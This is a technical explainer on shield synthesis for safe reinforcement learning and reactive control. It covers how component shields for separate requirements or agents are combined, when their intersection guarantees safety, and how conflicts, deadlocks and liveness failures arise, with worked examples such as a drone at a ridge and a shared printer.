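# Compositional and Factored Shield Synthesis for Systems with Several Requirements or Several Agents

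## What a shield is and why it is split

A shield is a filter between a controller and the system it controls that stops any action that could lead to a violation of a stated safety requirement. A program computes the shield in advance from a model of the system, so the safety guarantee holds for any controller added later. Often that controller is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error and, without a shield, will try some dangerous actions. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are hardware and software that respond to a continual stream of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied a shield to a learning agent.

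A monolithic shield is a single shield that covers the whole requirement and the whole system. It is the best kind of shield, but engineers can compute it only for small systems, because each variable, requirement or agent added to the model multiplies the number of states. For larger systems, they compute several component shields, each for a part of the problem, and run them side by side. Whether these together work as well as a monolithic shield depends on how the engineers divide the problem.

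### The model and the requirement

The model is a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states $S$, a set of actions $Act$, and a relation $T$ that contains $(s, a, s')$ whenever action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to state $s'$. An action may have several possible successors. The controller picks the action, and the environment (wind, a slipping wheel, another driver) determines which successor follows. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) obtains such a system from a probabilistic model by dropping the probabilities and treating every transition with probability above zero as possible. It also requires every state to have at least one action.

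The simplest safety requirement is a set of safe states $\phi \subseteq S$, and a run of the system is safe if it never leaves that set. "The two robots are never in the same cell" fits this form. Many requirements don't, because they concern the order of events. Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank whose inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The current water level and valve position are not enough to tell whether opening the valve now would break that rule; one also needs to know when it last closed.

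Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". The closing half of the valve rule is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). A requirement is a safety requirement if every violation shows up after finitely many steps. A standard translation turns the formula for such a requirement into an automaton, a small machine that reads the run step by step. For the closing half, the automaton needs the states "open", "closed, two more steps to go", "closed, one more to go" and "closed and free to open", plus an error state that it enters if the valve opens too early and never leaves. Pairing each state of the model with each state of the automaton gives a product system, whose safe states are the pairs without the error state. This turns a rule about histories into a set of states,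 but makes the state space larger.

### The safety game

A shield has to look more than one step ahead to keep a system safe. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so a shield that intervenes only in the last metre is useless. Shield synthesis therefore treats the problem as a two-player game in which the controller tries to stay in safe states forever and the environment may pick any successor that the model permits, including the worst one.

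The solution works backwards. Start with the unsafe states and mark them as lost. Then mark every state in which each available action has at least one successor already marked, since from there the environment can force the loss. Repeat until a round marks nothing new. The unmarked states are the winning region $W$, the largest set that satisfies

$$W = \phi \cap \{\, s : \text{some action } a \text{ in } s \text{ has all its successors in } W \,\}.$$

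Here is the procedure on a model of five states, a cart that may roll off a loading platform.

| State | Actions and possible successors | Marked as lost | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait → Dock; forward → Floor | never | wait, forward |
| Floor | back → Dock; forward → Ramp | never | back |
| Ramp | brake → Floor or Edge; forward → Edge | round 2 | none |
| Edge | brake → Ramp or Fallen; forward → Fallen | round 1 | none |
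| Fallen | stay → Fallen | at the start | none |

The first round marks only Edge as losing, because both of its actions may end in Fallen. The second round marks Ramp, because Edge is now losing. The third round marks nothing, because Floor has a way back to Dock, so the procedure stops with Dock and Floor as the winning region. The shield therefore blocks "forward" on the floor, two moves before a fall could happen, even though the brake on the ramp may well work. If the brake always worked in the model, Ramp would stay in the winning region and the shield would allow "forward" on the floor. The guarantee and the restrictions both depend on the model, so a mistake in it undermines the guarantee or makes the shield too restrictive.

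The same computation for the water tank runs on a product of 602 states and yields thresholds a person can check by hand. The tank must stay below 100 litres, inflow can reach 2 litres a second, and an opened valve stays open for three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres if nobody draws water. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The tank must also not run dry, and three seconds of closure can drain 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

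### The most permissive shield

A shield, stated exactly, is a rule that gives every state in the winning region a non-empty set of allowed actions, such that no run following the rule ever leaves the safe states. Many rules qualify. In the cart example, one could also forbid "forward" at the dock and keep the cart parked for good. What one wants is the shield that forbids the least, and for safety requirements there is exactly one:

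$$\nabla^*(s) = \{\, a : \text{every successor of } s \text{ under } a \text{ lies in } W \,\}.$$

The most permissive shield is unique because shields can be merged. Two shields for the same requirement merge into one that allows, in each state, every action that either of them allows. An action that one of them allows leads only to states from which that shield can stay safe forever, and those states belong to the winning region by definition. The merged shield therefore never leaves the winning region, however a controller switches between the two. Merging all the shields for the requirement likewise gives a shield, which allows every action that any of them allows. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites this as a classical result and adds that the most permissive shield needs no memory beyond the current state (of the product system, where there is an automaton). *Synthesizing Permissive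 Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) states that finding the moves to forbid, those that leave the winning region, takes time linear in the number of transitions.

Neither half of this holds far beyond plain safety. Suppose the requirement is to reach a goal eventually. Any finite wait is acceptable, but a rule that permits every finite wait also permits waiting forever. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz state that in parity games, a class of games that covers such requirements, there may be no winning strategy that includes the behaviour of all the others. Probabilities break the merging argument in another way. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) consider a system that moves at random to one of two states, each with a risky action that leads to disaster, where the tolerated probability of disaster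 is one half. A policy may take the risky action in either state, but not in both. A shield that sees only the current state must therefore block a safe policy or allow an unsafe one. From this they prove that no shield for probabilistic safety can be both safe and maximally permissive.

Whether a shield is "most permissive" also depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, there is some environment consistent with the model in which that action would carry a real chance of violation, whatever the learner did afterwards. The action may still be safe in the actual environment, so a shield computed from a coarse model can block safe actions even when it is optimal for that model.

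### Masking and replacing

Alshiekh and colleagues described two places to put a shield, and researchers still use both. In preemptive shielding, now usually called pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, now usually called post-shielding, the agent chooses first, and the shield replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

Masking leaves the decision with the learner, but the learning algorithm has to support masks. Replacing works with any controller, including a finished one that can't be retrained. Its weakness is in assigning reward, because the agent chose one action and the system executed another. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the blocked action or giving it the reward of its replacement. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions. They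 also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a current tool that provides both masking and replacement as wrappers around a standard learning environment. One wrapper gives the agent a yes-or-no mask over actions, and the other calls a replacement function that the user writes, such as "brake".

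Heck and colleagues show how to convert either form into the other, so for a single shield the choice is mostly one of convenience. The choice matters more with several shields, because masks can be intersected in any order, but two replacements may substitute different actions.

### How fast the size grows

An algorithm that runs in time linear in the number of states can still take too long, because the number of joint states is the product of the agents' individual state counts. Ten robots with 100 possible positions each have $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ joint states. A machine that processed a billion states per second would need about 3,000 years to visit each of them once. If every robot has five moves, each joint state also has nearly ten million joint actions, which are combinations of what all the agents do in one step. But if the requirement is only that no two robots collide, it concerns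 pairs of robots. There are 45 pairs with 10,000 states each, or 450,000 states in all.

Adding requirements multiplies the number of states in the same way. Six automata of 10 states each have a product of a million states, or fewer if some combinations are unreachable. With a model of 10,000 states, the monolithic game has up to $10^{10}$ states, while six separate games, one per requirement, have 600,000 in total.

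The first remedy is to leave irrelevant features out of the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a drone whose collision shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address. It also reports that current methods can handle billions of states. But Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *UPPAAL COSHY* that leaving out the wrong variable can change the model's behaviour and produce an unsound shield. This remedy also doesn't help with the ten robots, because all their positions matter.

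Experiments confirm this arithmetic. For a platoon of three cars, two of them controlled, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a monolithic shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% of it done. When they cut the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, which considerably shrinks the state space, the computation took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for shields split by car. The split computation was fast partly because the cars are alike and one small shield serves for each, but computing that shield twice would still have taken far less time than computing the monolithic one. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) could not compute a shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

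Growth is even steeper when the controller cannot see the exact state, because the game must then track the set of states the system might be in, and a model with $n$ states has about $2^n$ such sets. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), synthesis timed out on a maze of only 401 states, but took 1,605 seconds in total when the maze was split into submodels of 145 states. Splitting also adds overhead. On the smallest maze, with 37 states, synthesis took 2 seconds with splitting and 1 second without, so a system that can be handled whole probably should not be split.

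### Three ways to split, and what to ask of each

An engineer can split a shield by requirement. One shield monitors the fuel, another prevents collisions, and each uses only the variables and the automaton its requirement needs. The controller may take an action if every shield allows it.

A shield can be split into smaller shields that each cover one region of the state space. For example, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide a corridor of six cells between two shields, one for cells 1 to 3 and the other for cells 4 to 6. To cross from the first region to the second, a robot requests to leave the first shield and join the second, and it must wait unless both shields allow the move.

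The third way to split a shield is by agent. Each car in the platoon carries its own shield, which takes as input the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Each shield works on a projection, which is the model reduced to the variables that one agent observes. Once deployed, it doesn't need to communicate with the other shields.

Papers use the names for these methods inconsistently. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues call their regional shields "factored", while *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "factorised" as a synonym for "decentralised" and "Cartesian factorisation" for splitting a finished joint shield into one shield per agent. It is therefore safer to check what a paper divides than to rely on its title. Different ways of splitting can also be combined. For example, a fleet of robots might have a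 fuel shield for each robot and collision shields for each room.

Any split raises three questions: whether the whole requirement still holds when every component shield works correctly, whether some action is always allowed, and how much safe behaviour the split forbids that the monolithic shield would have allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arcade game that shows how the second condition could fail. A submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and must not surface without rescued divers while it has enough oxygen. The two rules are compatible only if "enough" means the same thing for both. Otherwise there is a conflict, which is a reachable state in which the shields have no allowed action in common.

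A small example from Brorholt and colleagues illustrates the first and the last of these. Two agents each start at position 0, and each may stay or move to position 1. The only unsafe state is the one with both agents at 1. Each agent's move looks safe on its own, because position 1 is safe as long as the other agent is elsewhere. Two shields built on this basis allow both agents to move at once, which leads to the unsafe state. A joint shield would allow three of the four joint actions at the start. Independent shields can allow at most two of those three, by letting one agent move and requiring the other to stay. The choice of which agent may move is arbitrary, and neither choice allows everything the other does, so separate shields have no single most permissive solution.

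## Combining shields for separate requirements: guarantees, conflicts and deadlocks

The simplest way to split a shield keeps the model whole and divides only the requirement. Suppose the controller observes the full state and the system has to satisfy the safety requirements $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$. An engineer computes the most permissive shield $\nabla_i^*$ for each requirement as if it were the only one. At run time every shield lists the actions it allows in the current state, and the controller picks an action that is on all the lists:

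$$\nabla_\cap(s) = \nabla_1^*(s) \cap \dots \cap \nabla_n^*(s).$$

Different teams can build the shields in parallel, and adding a requirement means synthesizing one new shield instead of solving a new joint game. Avni, Henzinger and colleagues point out in *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) that a modular design of this kind also lets an operator add or remove a requirement after deployment.

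### What the intersection guarantees

If the initial state lies in every shield's winning region, and $\nabla_\cap(s)$ is non-empty in every state $s$ reachable under $\nabla_\cap$, then every run that follows $\nabla_\cap$ from the initial state satisfies all the requirements forever.

This holds because every action in a run that follows $\nabla_\cap$ is on the list of every $\nabla_i^*$, so every $\nabla_i^*$ allows the whole run. No run that $\nabla_i^*$ allows ever leaves $\phi_i$, so the run stays within every $\phi_i$. Since the intersection is never empty along the run, the controller always has an allowed next action and the run can go on forever.

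Brorholt and colleagues prove a version of this for shields of different agents. They call two shields compatible if they share an allowed action in every state, and define the combination only for compatible shields. However, checking this condition in the reachable states is enough.

Under the same condition, splitting the shield loses no permissiveness. Every reachable state belongs to the joint winning region, because $\nabla_\cap$ keeps the system safe from there, so the monolithic shield allows every action that $\nabla_\cap$ allows. Conversely, an action that the monolithic shield allows leaves all the requirements satisfiable, so each component shield allows it too. The two shields therefore allow the same actions in every reachable state. This requires each component shield to be the most permissive one. If one shield allows only "left" and another only "right" where both could have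 allowed "wait", the intersection is empty when it need not be.

Every shield also has to apply at every step. Avni and colleagues consider planners that take turns at random, where one planner must keep the system out of a forbidden place and a second planner sometimes goes there. If the second planner has a fixed positive probability of getting each turn, the system eventually enters the forbidden place with probability 1. They therefore make each planner send its list of safe moves to whichever planner has the turn, and that planner must choose a move that is on every list.

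### Three conditions that are easy to break

The component requirements together have to imply the global one: $\phi_1 \cap \dots \cap \phi_n \subseteq \phi$. Suppose two pumps share a circuit whose breaker trips at 15 amperes, and each pump has a shield that limits it to 10. Even if both shields work perfectly, the pumps can draw 20 amperes together and trip the breaker.

The model also has to include every transition that can happen. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe when parked but not at high speed. If a model records only positions and assumes the car can stop within one step, it has no transition in which the car slides into the wall. A shield computed from that model will let the car drive at the wall, and intersecting it with other shields helps only if one of them blocks that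 move.

The third condition is that each shield must update its state from the action the system executed, which may differ from the one the controller proposed. Suppose the water tank, whose valve must keep each setting for three seconds, is nearly dry, the valve is open, and the controller proposes to close it. The water-level shield replaces "close" with "open". If the timing shield records the proposal, its automaton moves to "closed, two more steps to go" and allows only "close" at the next step, while the level shield allows only "open". The shields then conflict even though the requirements are compatible. Plain masking avoids this problem as long as the actuators carry out the proposed action, because the controller can propose only actions that every shield allows.

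Correcting an output can also make it unclear which state to track. In the traffic-light example of *Shield Synthesis* (2015), the shield may correct green in both directions to green in one direction or to red in both. The faulty output doesn't show which correction is right, so the shield keeps monitoring the design from both corresponding automaton states.

### The drone at the ridge

The intersection may be empty. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the winning regions of two requirements, and let $W$ be the winning region of both together. A controller that can satisfy both requirements forever can also satisfy each one, so $W \subseteq W_1 \cap W_2$. The reverse inclusion can fail because a state in $W_1 \cap W_2$ may have no action that is safe for both requirements.

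A small drone is in front of a ridge and can either wait or enter the ridge zone. Inside the zone it can only climb, which takes it above an airspace limit, or descend, which takes it into the terrain.

| State | Actions and successors | Airspace shield allows | Terrain shield allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | wait → Outside; enter → Ridge | wait, enter | wait, enter | wait, enter |
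| Ridge | climb → Too high; descend → Crashed | descend | climb | none |
| Too high | stay → Too high | none | stay | none |
| Crashed | stay → Crashed | stay | none | none |

The airspace shield allows "descend" from the ridge because a crash breaks no airspace limit, and the terrain shield allows "climb", so both winning regions contain Outside and Ridge. Solving the joint game marks Too high and Crashed as lost at the start and Ridge as lost in the first round, which leaves only Outside. The monolithic shield would therefore allow the drone only to wait.

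Neither component shield contains an error. The empty list appears at the ridge, but the decision that caused it came one step earlier, in a state where the two shields agreed completely. A test that checks only whether the shields agree in the current state would not have caught the problem.

Avni and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the requirements are mutually safety-closed, meaning that any finite path that can be extended to satisfy each requirement separately can also be extended to satisfy all of them together. Under this assumption, they prove that the intersection of the winning regions has no dead ends in graphs without an adversarial environment. The path from Outside to Ridge violates the assumption because the drone can continue it by respecting the airspace or by avoiding the terrain, but cannot do both. The theory of discrete-event systems has a closely related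 test called nonconflict.

*SafeSpace* (2026) uses the fact that the union of control-invariant sets, which are sets a controller can keep the system inside forever, is also control invariant. The controller only has to keep the system in one of the sets it currently occupies. An intersection of such sets may not be control invariant, because a single action has to keep the system in all of them at once.

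Momentum causes the same trouble in continuous systems. Control engineers often build safety filters from control barrier functions, each of which defines a safe set and restricts the inputs the controller may apply near the set's boundary. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) describes a point mass that moves at speed 1 towards the corner between two walls and can accelerate by at most 1 along each axis. If the walls meet at a right angle and the corner is a quarter of a unit straight ahead, the mass can just miss either wall by braking fully and pushing fully sideways away from it. But the two walls require opposite sideways pushes, and braking alone takes half a unit ($v^2/2a = 1/2$), so the mass must hit a wall even though each filter on its own had a valid input.

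### How a conflict shows up in practice

When the shields leave no allowed action, the software still has to do something. Gymnasium, a standard library for reinforcement learning environments, has a function that draws a random action from those a mask allows. If the mask allows none, the function returns the first action in the space, according to Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.spaces.discrete*. If the programmer numbered "descend" first, the drone flies into the terrain and the program reports nothing unusual. A neural network policy can also fail without warning. If the code gives every blocked action the same very low score, and every action is blocked, all the scores are equal and the policy picks at random.

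When shields that replace actions conflict, the last one to run determines the action. If a drone's airspace shield changes "climb" to "descend" and its terrain shield then changes "descend" back to "climb", the drone climbs. By choosing the order, the engineers have ranked the two requirements, probably without meaning to. If the program instead keeps passing the action between the shields until both accept it, it never finishes.

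A list can be empty even when the shields do not conflict. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) note in *Follow the STARs* that a policy may put all its probability on one unsafe action. Blocking that action then leaves nothing to sample from, even if other actions are safe. Adding a small probability to every action solves this problem, but it does not resolve the drone's conflict at the ridge. An engineer can tell the two cases apart using a log that records each shield's list as well as the final action.

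Aviation has a similar problem at the level of whole organisations. The Air and Space Academy's *Danger of interactions between uncoordinated automated systems* warns that engineers often develop ground-based and airborne protective systems independently, which can make them inconsistent even though both aim to prevent accidents. One of its examples is the interaction between an aircraft's on-board collision avoidance system and ground controllers' conflict alert.

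### Finding conflicts before deployment

A reachability check determines whether the intersection theorem applies. The program starts from the initial state of the product of the model with all the automata and intersects the lists. If the intersection is empty, the program reports a conflict and the path that led to it. Otherwise, it adds every possible successor of every allowed action to the states still to examine, and repeats this until it finds no new states. On the drone, it finds the conflict after one step and returns the path "enter". Simulated runs are a poor substitute because they may miss the one environment move that leads to the conflict.

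The drawback is that the check runs on the large joint product that the split was supposed to avoid. In the earlier example with six requirements, this product has up to $10^{10}$ states. The check visits only the states that the system can reach under the combined rule, which may be far fewer, but this is not guaranteed.

A test that needs less computation is often enough. It marks, for each shield, the states in which that shield blocks at least one action. If no reachable state is marked by two different shields, there is no conflict, because at most one shield blocks actions in each state, and it always leaves at least one action allowed. One can run this test on two requirements at a time. The six requirements in the example form 15 pairs with at most a million states each, or at most 15 million in all. A state marked by two shields may still have an action that both allow, so it needs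 a further check. Breeden and Panagou report that most work on several barrier functions assumes an equivalent condition, namely that the functions act on separate inputs or that only one of them is active at a time.

Checking that every two shields have an action in common is not enough. If three shields allow {left, wait}, {wait, right} and {left, right}, each pair shares an action, but no action is allowed by all three.

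### What the remedies cost

Recomputing gives the exact answer. The program works backwards as in any safety game, starting from the states whose intersected list is empty. In the drone example, it deletes Ridge and then removes "enter", which yields the monolithic shield. Cano and colleagues use this kind of backward propagation for a car that must stay clear of a wall while obeying limits on its speed, acceleration and higher derivatives. One instance took 48 seconds and about 2.5 gigabytes of memory, and a larger one did not finish within their 60-second limit. Algorithms that add the requirements one at a time can remove conflicts during synthesis with less computation. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the US Air Force Research Laboratory integrated its fighter aircraft's automatic systems for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions into a single system.

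Breeden and Panagou propose holding some control authority in reserve by designing each filter as though the system had weaker actuators. Under certain conditions, the real actuators can then satisfy all the filters at once. In the corner example, suppose each filter assumes only half the acceleration along each axis. Each then starts braking half a unit before the corner, which is exactly the distance that joint braking needs. The drawback is that the mass also brakes early when only one wall is near. If conflicts remain in some states, they remove those states with an iterative algorithm.

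Ranking the requirements does not change the shields themselves. The controller starts with the actions that the top-ranked shield allows, narrows them with each shield in turn, and skips any shield that would leave no action. The top-ranked requirement is still guaranteed, because its shield allows every executed action, but the others lose their guarantee. With terrain ranked first, the drone enters the zone and climbs through the airspace limit, although it could have respected both rules by waiting. Once above the limit, it is outside the airspace shield's winning region, so that shield cannot help it return. Ranking agents instead of requirements has similar limits. Brorholt and colleagues describe an earlier method in which agents resolve safety violations in an agreed order of priority, but an agent with no other option may still disturb those ranked above it.

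A backup action, such as landing or braking, helps only if it is new to the model. If the model already contained an action that was safe for every requirement, all the shields would allow it and there would be no conflict. The engineer must therefore add a new action, such as a tight turn out of the zone, and recompute the shields, or accept a backup that violates a requirement. Model-predictive shielding simulates the proposed action for one step and executes it only if a backup policy can keep the system safe from the resulting state onward. This would stop the drone outside the ridge zone. But it confines the system to states that the backup policy can handle and, as Brorholt and colleagues note, assumes a deterministic environment.

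The last option is to weaken a requirement. If the airspace authority tolerates an extra 30 metres above the ridge, "climb" is on both lists and the conflict disappears. The guarantee then covers only the weaker rule, so someone responsible for the airspace has to agree to it. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) builds the weakening into the shield. A shield that blocks every action above a fixed level of risk may block them all, so this one compares each action with the safest available and always allows at least that one, though it may still be very dangerous.

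### A robot trapped between two others

Collision shields for pairs of robots take far less computation than a joint shield, but they can conflict just as the airspace and terrain shields do. For example, a robot may be in a narrow corridor with an exit at each end while another robot approaches from each side. The shield it shares with its left neighbour allows only a retreat to the right, and the one it shares with its right neighbour allows only a retreat to the left, so no action satisfies both. Each shield is correct for its pair because its model omits the third robot and treats the corridor behind the retreating robot as empty.

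*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor et al., 2025) shows that a safety filter designed for pairs of agents can fail when there are three. It uses simulated air taxis, which cannot stop in flight and turn slowly. The filter kept two aircraft apart even when they started near the edge of their safe set. With three aircraft, every pair started inside its safe set and every aircraft tried to avoid a collision, yet they came closer than the required separation. Control theorists call the gap between the intersection of the pairwise safe sets and the true joint safe set a "leaky corner". Choi and colleagues describe finding these gaps without redoing the analysis under all the constraints as an open problem.

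They solve this by preventing too many aircraft from coming close together. For each pair, they compute one safe set that assumes both aircraft cooperate and a smaller one that assumes the other aircraft behaves as dangerously as possible. They prove that an aircraft can avoid all its neighbours if it is in the cooperative safe set with all of them and in the worst-case safe set with all but one. It can then coordinate with that one neighbour, while the others can stay clear whatever the first aircraft does. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, this means at most one other aircraft within 4,600 feet, which limits how many can share the airspace.

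The result covers only collisions involving the aircraft in question, so its neighbours may still come into conflict with one another. Keeping every aircraft inside this set also takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues train the agents to avoid having more than one neighbour within range, and have the filter deal with the most urgent pair first. This makes conflicts rarer but doesn't rule them out. Existing collision avoidance systems for airliners likewise assume that an encounter involves at most two aircraft, and rely on earlier traffic planning to ensure this.

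### Why intersection fails for liveness

A liveness requirement states that something good must eventually happen, and no finite run can violate it. Avni and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must serve coffee in the left room and reach the right room, with two corridor cells between them. The robot can satisfy both requirements by visiting one room and then the other.

Suppose each room's shield blocks only moves that would put its room out of reach. No move does this, because the robot can still reach either room after any finite wait. Both shields therefore allow everything, and their intersection lets the robot pace between the two corridor cells forever. The intersection theorem doesn't apply, because its proof requires that every run a shield allows satisfies that shield's requirement, and pacing forever satisfies neither requirement. Stricter shields that allow only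 moves towards their own room meet this condition. But in the corridor one then allows only "left" and the other only "right", so their intersection is empty there even though the requirements are compatible.

Letting the two strict shields take turns is no better, because the robot keeps stepping left and then right. Avni and colleagues show that choosing at random whose turn it is brings this robot to both rooms with probability 1, because a long enough streak in each direction eventually occurs. Random turns still fail for some planners. In one of their examples, each planner sets off for its goal only at time steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The chance of being in the right place at one of these moments shrinks so quickly that the system may stop visiting a goal altogether. They prove that random turns succeed if the goals are ones the system must visit again and again, every place on the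 map is reachable from every other, and every planner has finite memory.

Anand and colleagues make the shield depend on history instead. Each time the system misses a chance to make progress, their shield adds a fixed amount to the weight of the actions that would have made progress. It resets the count of missed chances once the system takes one of those actions. With an increment of 0.1, an action that the policy would choose 5% of the time has a weight of 0.55 after five missed chances, or a probability of about 37% after rescaling. A cut-off removes actions whose probability has become very small, so the system is certain to make progress after finitely many chances. With several requirements, the method still has to resolve conflicts between them, and its guarantee holds only inside the joint winning region.

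For many engineering tasks, a deadline is simpler. "Recharge within 50 steps" is a safety requirement because any violation shows up by the fiftieth step, so the intersection theorem applies to it. The step counter makes the state space about 50 times larger, and the deadline rules out some slower but acceptable behaviour. Two deadlines can also conflict, but a reachability check will find the conflict before deployment. No finite search for an empty list would have revealed the robot pacing in the corridor.

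## Synthesizing from a conjunction one requirement at a time

When component shields conflict, the joint game has to be solved, but it is often much smaller because the component shields have already ruled out actions that no joint shield could allow. Several algorithms in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification, use this idea. The specification is typically a long conjunction $\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n$ of short linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas over inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the controller sets. A specification is realizable if some controller satisfies it whatever inputs arrive.

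Synthesis tools usually return a single controller, but a most permissive shield has to allow every action that some safe controller might take. Computing a shield therefore probably takes longer than the published synthesis times for the same specification.

### Turning "eventually" into a safety requirement

Filiot, Jin and Raskin's *Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis* (2010) handles all of LTL, including liveness requirements, which may have no most permissive shield. It first replaces each conjunct with a stricter safety requirement, using a reduction from their earlier paper *An Antichain Algorithm for LTL Realizability*.

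The formula G(r → X F g), where F means "eventually", requires every request r to receive a grant g at some later step. A standard translation turns it into a universal co-Büchi automaton, which can follow several branches at once and accepts a run if every branch visits certain marked states only finitely often. Each request starts a new branch, which keeps returning to a marked "still waiting" state until a grant arrives. If no grant arrives, the branch visits that state forever and the automaton rejects the run.

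The reduction caps the number of marked visits on each branch at a constant $K$. Any branch that exceeds the cap does so after finitely many steps, so the capped requirement is a safety requirement. Each position of the resulting game stores one counter per automaton state. The counter holds the largest number of marked visits on any branch currently in that state, and the controller loses if a counter exceeds $K$. In the request example with $K = 1$, the controller can ignore a waiting user for one step but must then serve that user. The cap acts as a deadline, like the recharging deadline in the previous section, but the algorithm finds a workable value itself.

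A controller that meets the capped requirement also meets the original one. An automaton with $n$ states is realizable exactly when its capped version is realizable with the cap $K = 2n(n^{2n+2}+1)$, which is more than 8 million for four states. To avoid starting with such a large cap, the program tries $K = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, and stops at the first value for which the controller wins. That value was below 5 in all of Filiot and colleagues' examples. If the specification is unrealizable, this search would continue up to the bound. The longer version of the work, *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis* (2011), therefore also searches in parallel for an environment strategy that defeats every controller.

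The counters also save memory. If the controller can win from a position, it can win from any position with lower counters, so the program stores only the highest winning positions.

A synthesis tool can stop at the smallest $K$ that works because it needs only one controller. But a shield computed with $K = 1$ blocks every controller that keeps a user waiting for two steps, although the formula permits any finite wait. It makes more sense for a shield designer to set $K$ to the longest acceptable wait, even though this makes the game larger.

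### Why the product needs a second solve

Once every conjunct is a safety game, the program computes each one's most permissive shield, which Filiot and colleagues call a master plan. It then forms the product of the games, in which the controller may make only moves that all the component shields allow. Finally, it solves this reduced product as a safety game.

Two users sharing one printer illustrate why the last step is necessary. Each user's requests must eventually succeed, and the printer can never serve both users at once. With $K = 0$ the controller must serve every request immediately, so it fails when both users make requests at the same time. With $K = 1$ each user can miss one step. The table covers the positions in which both users are waiting.

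| Steps missed by users 1 and 2 | Moves that all component shields allow | Moves left after solving the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | serve 1, serve 2, serve neither | serve 1, serve 2 |
| 0 and 1 | serve 2 | serve 2 |
| 1 and 0 | serve 1 | serve 1 |
| 1 and 1 | none | position lost |

"Serve neither" is harmless for each user separately, but it leads to a position where both users are due at once, much as "enter" led the drone to the ridge. Solving the product removes this move. The controller can then alternate between the users forever, even if both keep sending requests.

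For safety games, this two-stage method gives exactly the monolithic shield. Write $\mathrm{MP}(G)$ for the most permissive shield of a game $G$, and $G[\Lambda]$ for the game in which the controller may make only the moves that $\Lambda$ allows. With $\Lambda_1 = \mathrm{MP}(G_1)$ and $\Lambda_2 = \mathrm{MP}(G_2)$, Filiot and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{MP}(G_1 \otimes G_2) = \mathrm{MP}(G_1[\Lambda_1] \otimes G_2[\Lambda_2]).$$

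As the previous section explained, each component shield allows every move that the joint shield allows, so the first stage deletes none of those moves. The reduced product gives the controller fewer moves and leaves the environment's moves unchanged, so a controller that is safe in the reduced product is also safe in the full product.

The argument relies on a single shield that contains every winning move. Büchi games, in which the controller must visit certain states infinitely often, have no such shield, so the method needs the cap. For liveness requirements, the result is exact only for the chosen $K$.

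Reductions in the component games multiply, so if solving each of six games removes half of its positions, the full product shrinks to one sixty-fourth of its original size. The first stage is wasted work if it removes no positions, because the product stays the same size.

Filiot and colleagues solve the product in two ways. The backward algorithm checks one step ahead for conflicts, deletes from each component the moves that no joint position still allows, and solves the components again until nothing changes. The forward algorithm explores only positions the system can reach from its starting point. Trying one promising move at a time makes the forward search faster but leaves parts of the game unexplored, so this version can find a controller but cannot produce the most permissive shield.

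### What two-stage solving saved

Filiot and colleagues compared the method with their best monolithic algorithm on 15 realizable examples from the test suite of Lily, an earlier synthesis tool. The split version was slower on eight, faster on five and equally fast on two. Most of these examples took less than a second with both methods, but on one of the larger ones splitting raised the time from 7.1 to 10.3 seconds. On a scheduler with an adjustable number of clients, splitting was faster at every size, and at the largest it cut the time from 28.8 to 4.0 seconds. Building the automaton for the whole formula had taken 26.5 of those 28.8 seconds, so most of the saving came from the translation into automata and little from solving the game.

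Their most realistic test was a buffer controller from an IBM tutorial, which passes data from two senders to a set of receivers, numbering from two to seven. Existing software could not build the automaton for the whole formula even with two receivers. With seven, the split method took just over half an hour, including the translation. The resulting controller had 149 states, compared with 2,399 in the component automata combined. *Acacia+, a Tool for LTL Synthesis* (2012) describes a later tool that also offers a compositional approach for large conjunctions.

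### Splitting by outputs

Some specifications need no second solve. Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing (2021), in *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis*, prove that parts of a specification can be solved separately if they share no outputs, though they may share inputs, and if together they allow exactly the behaviour that the whole specification allows. The whole is then realizable if and only if every part is.

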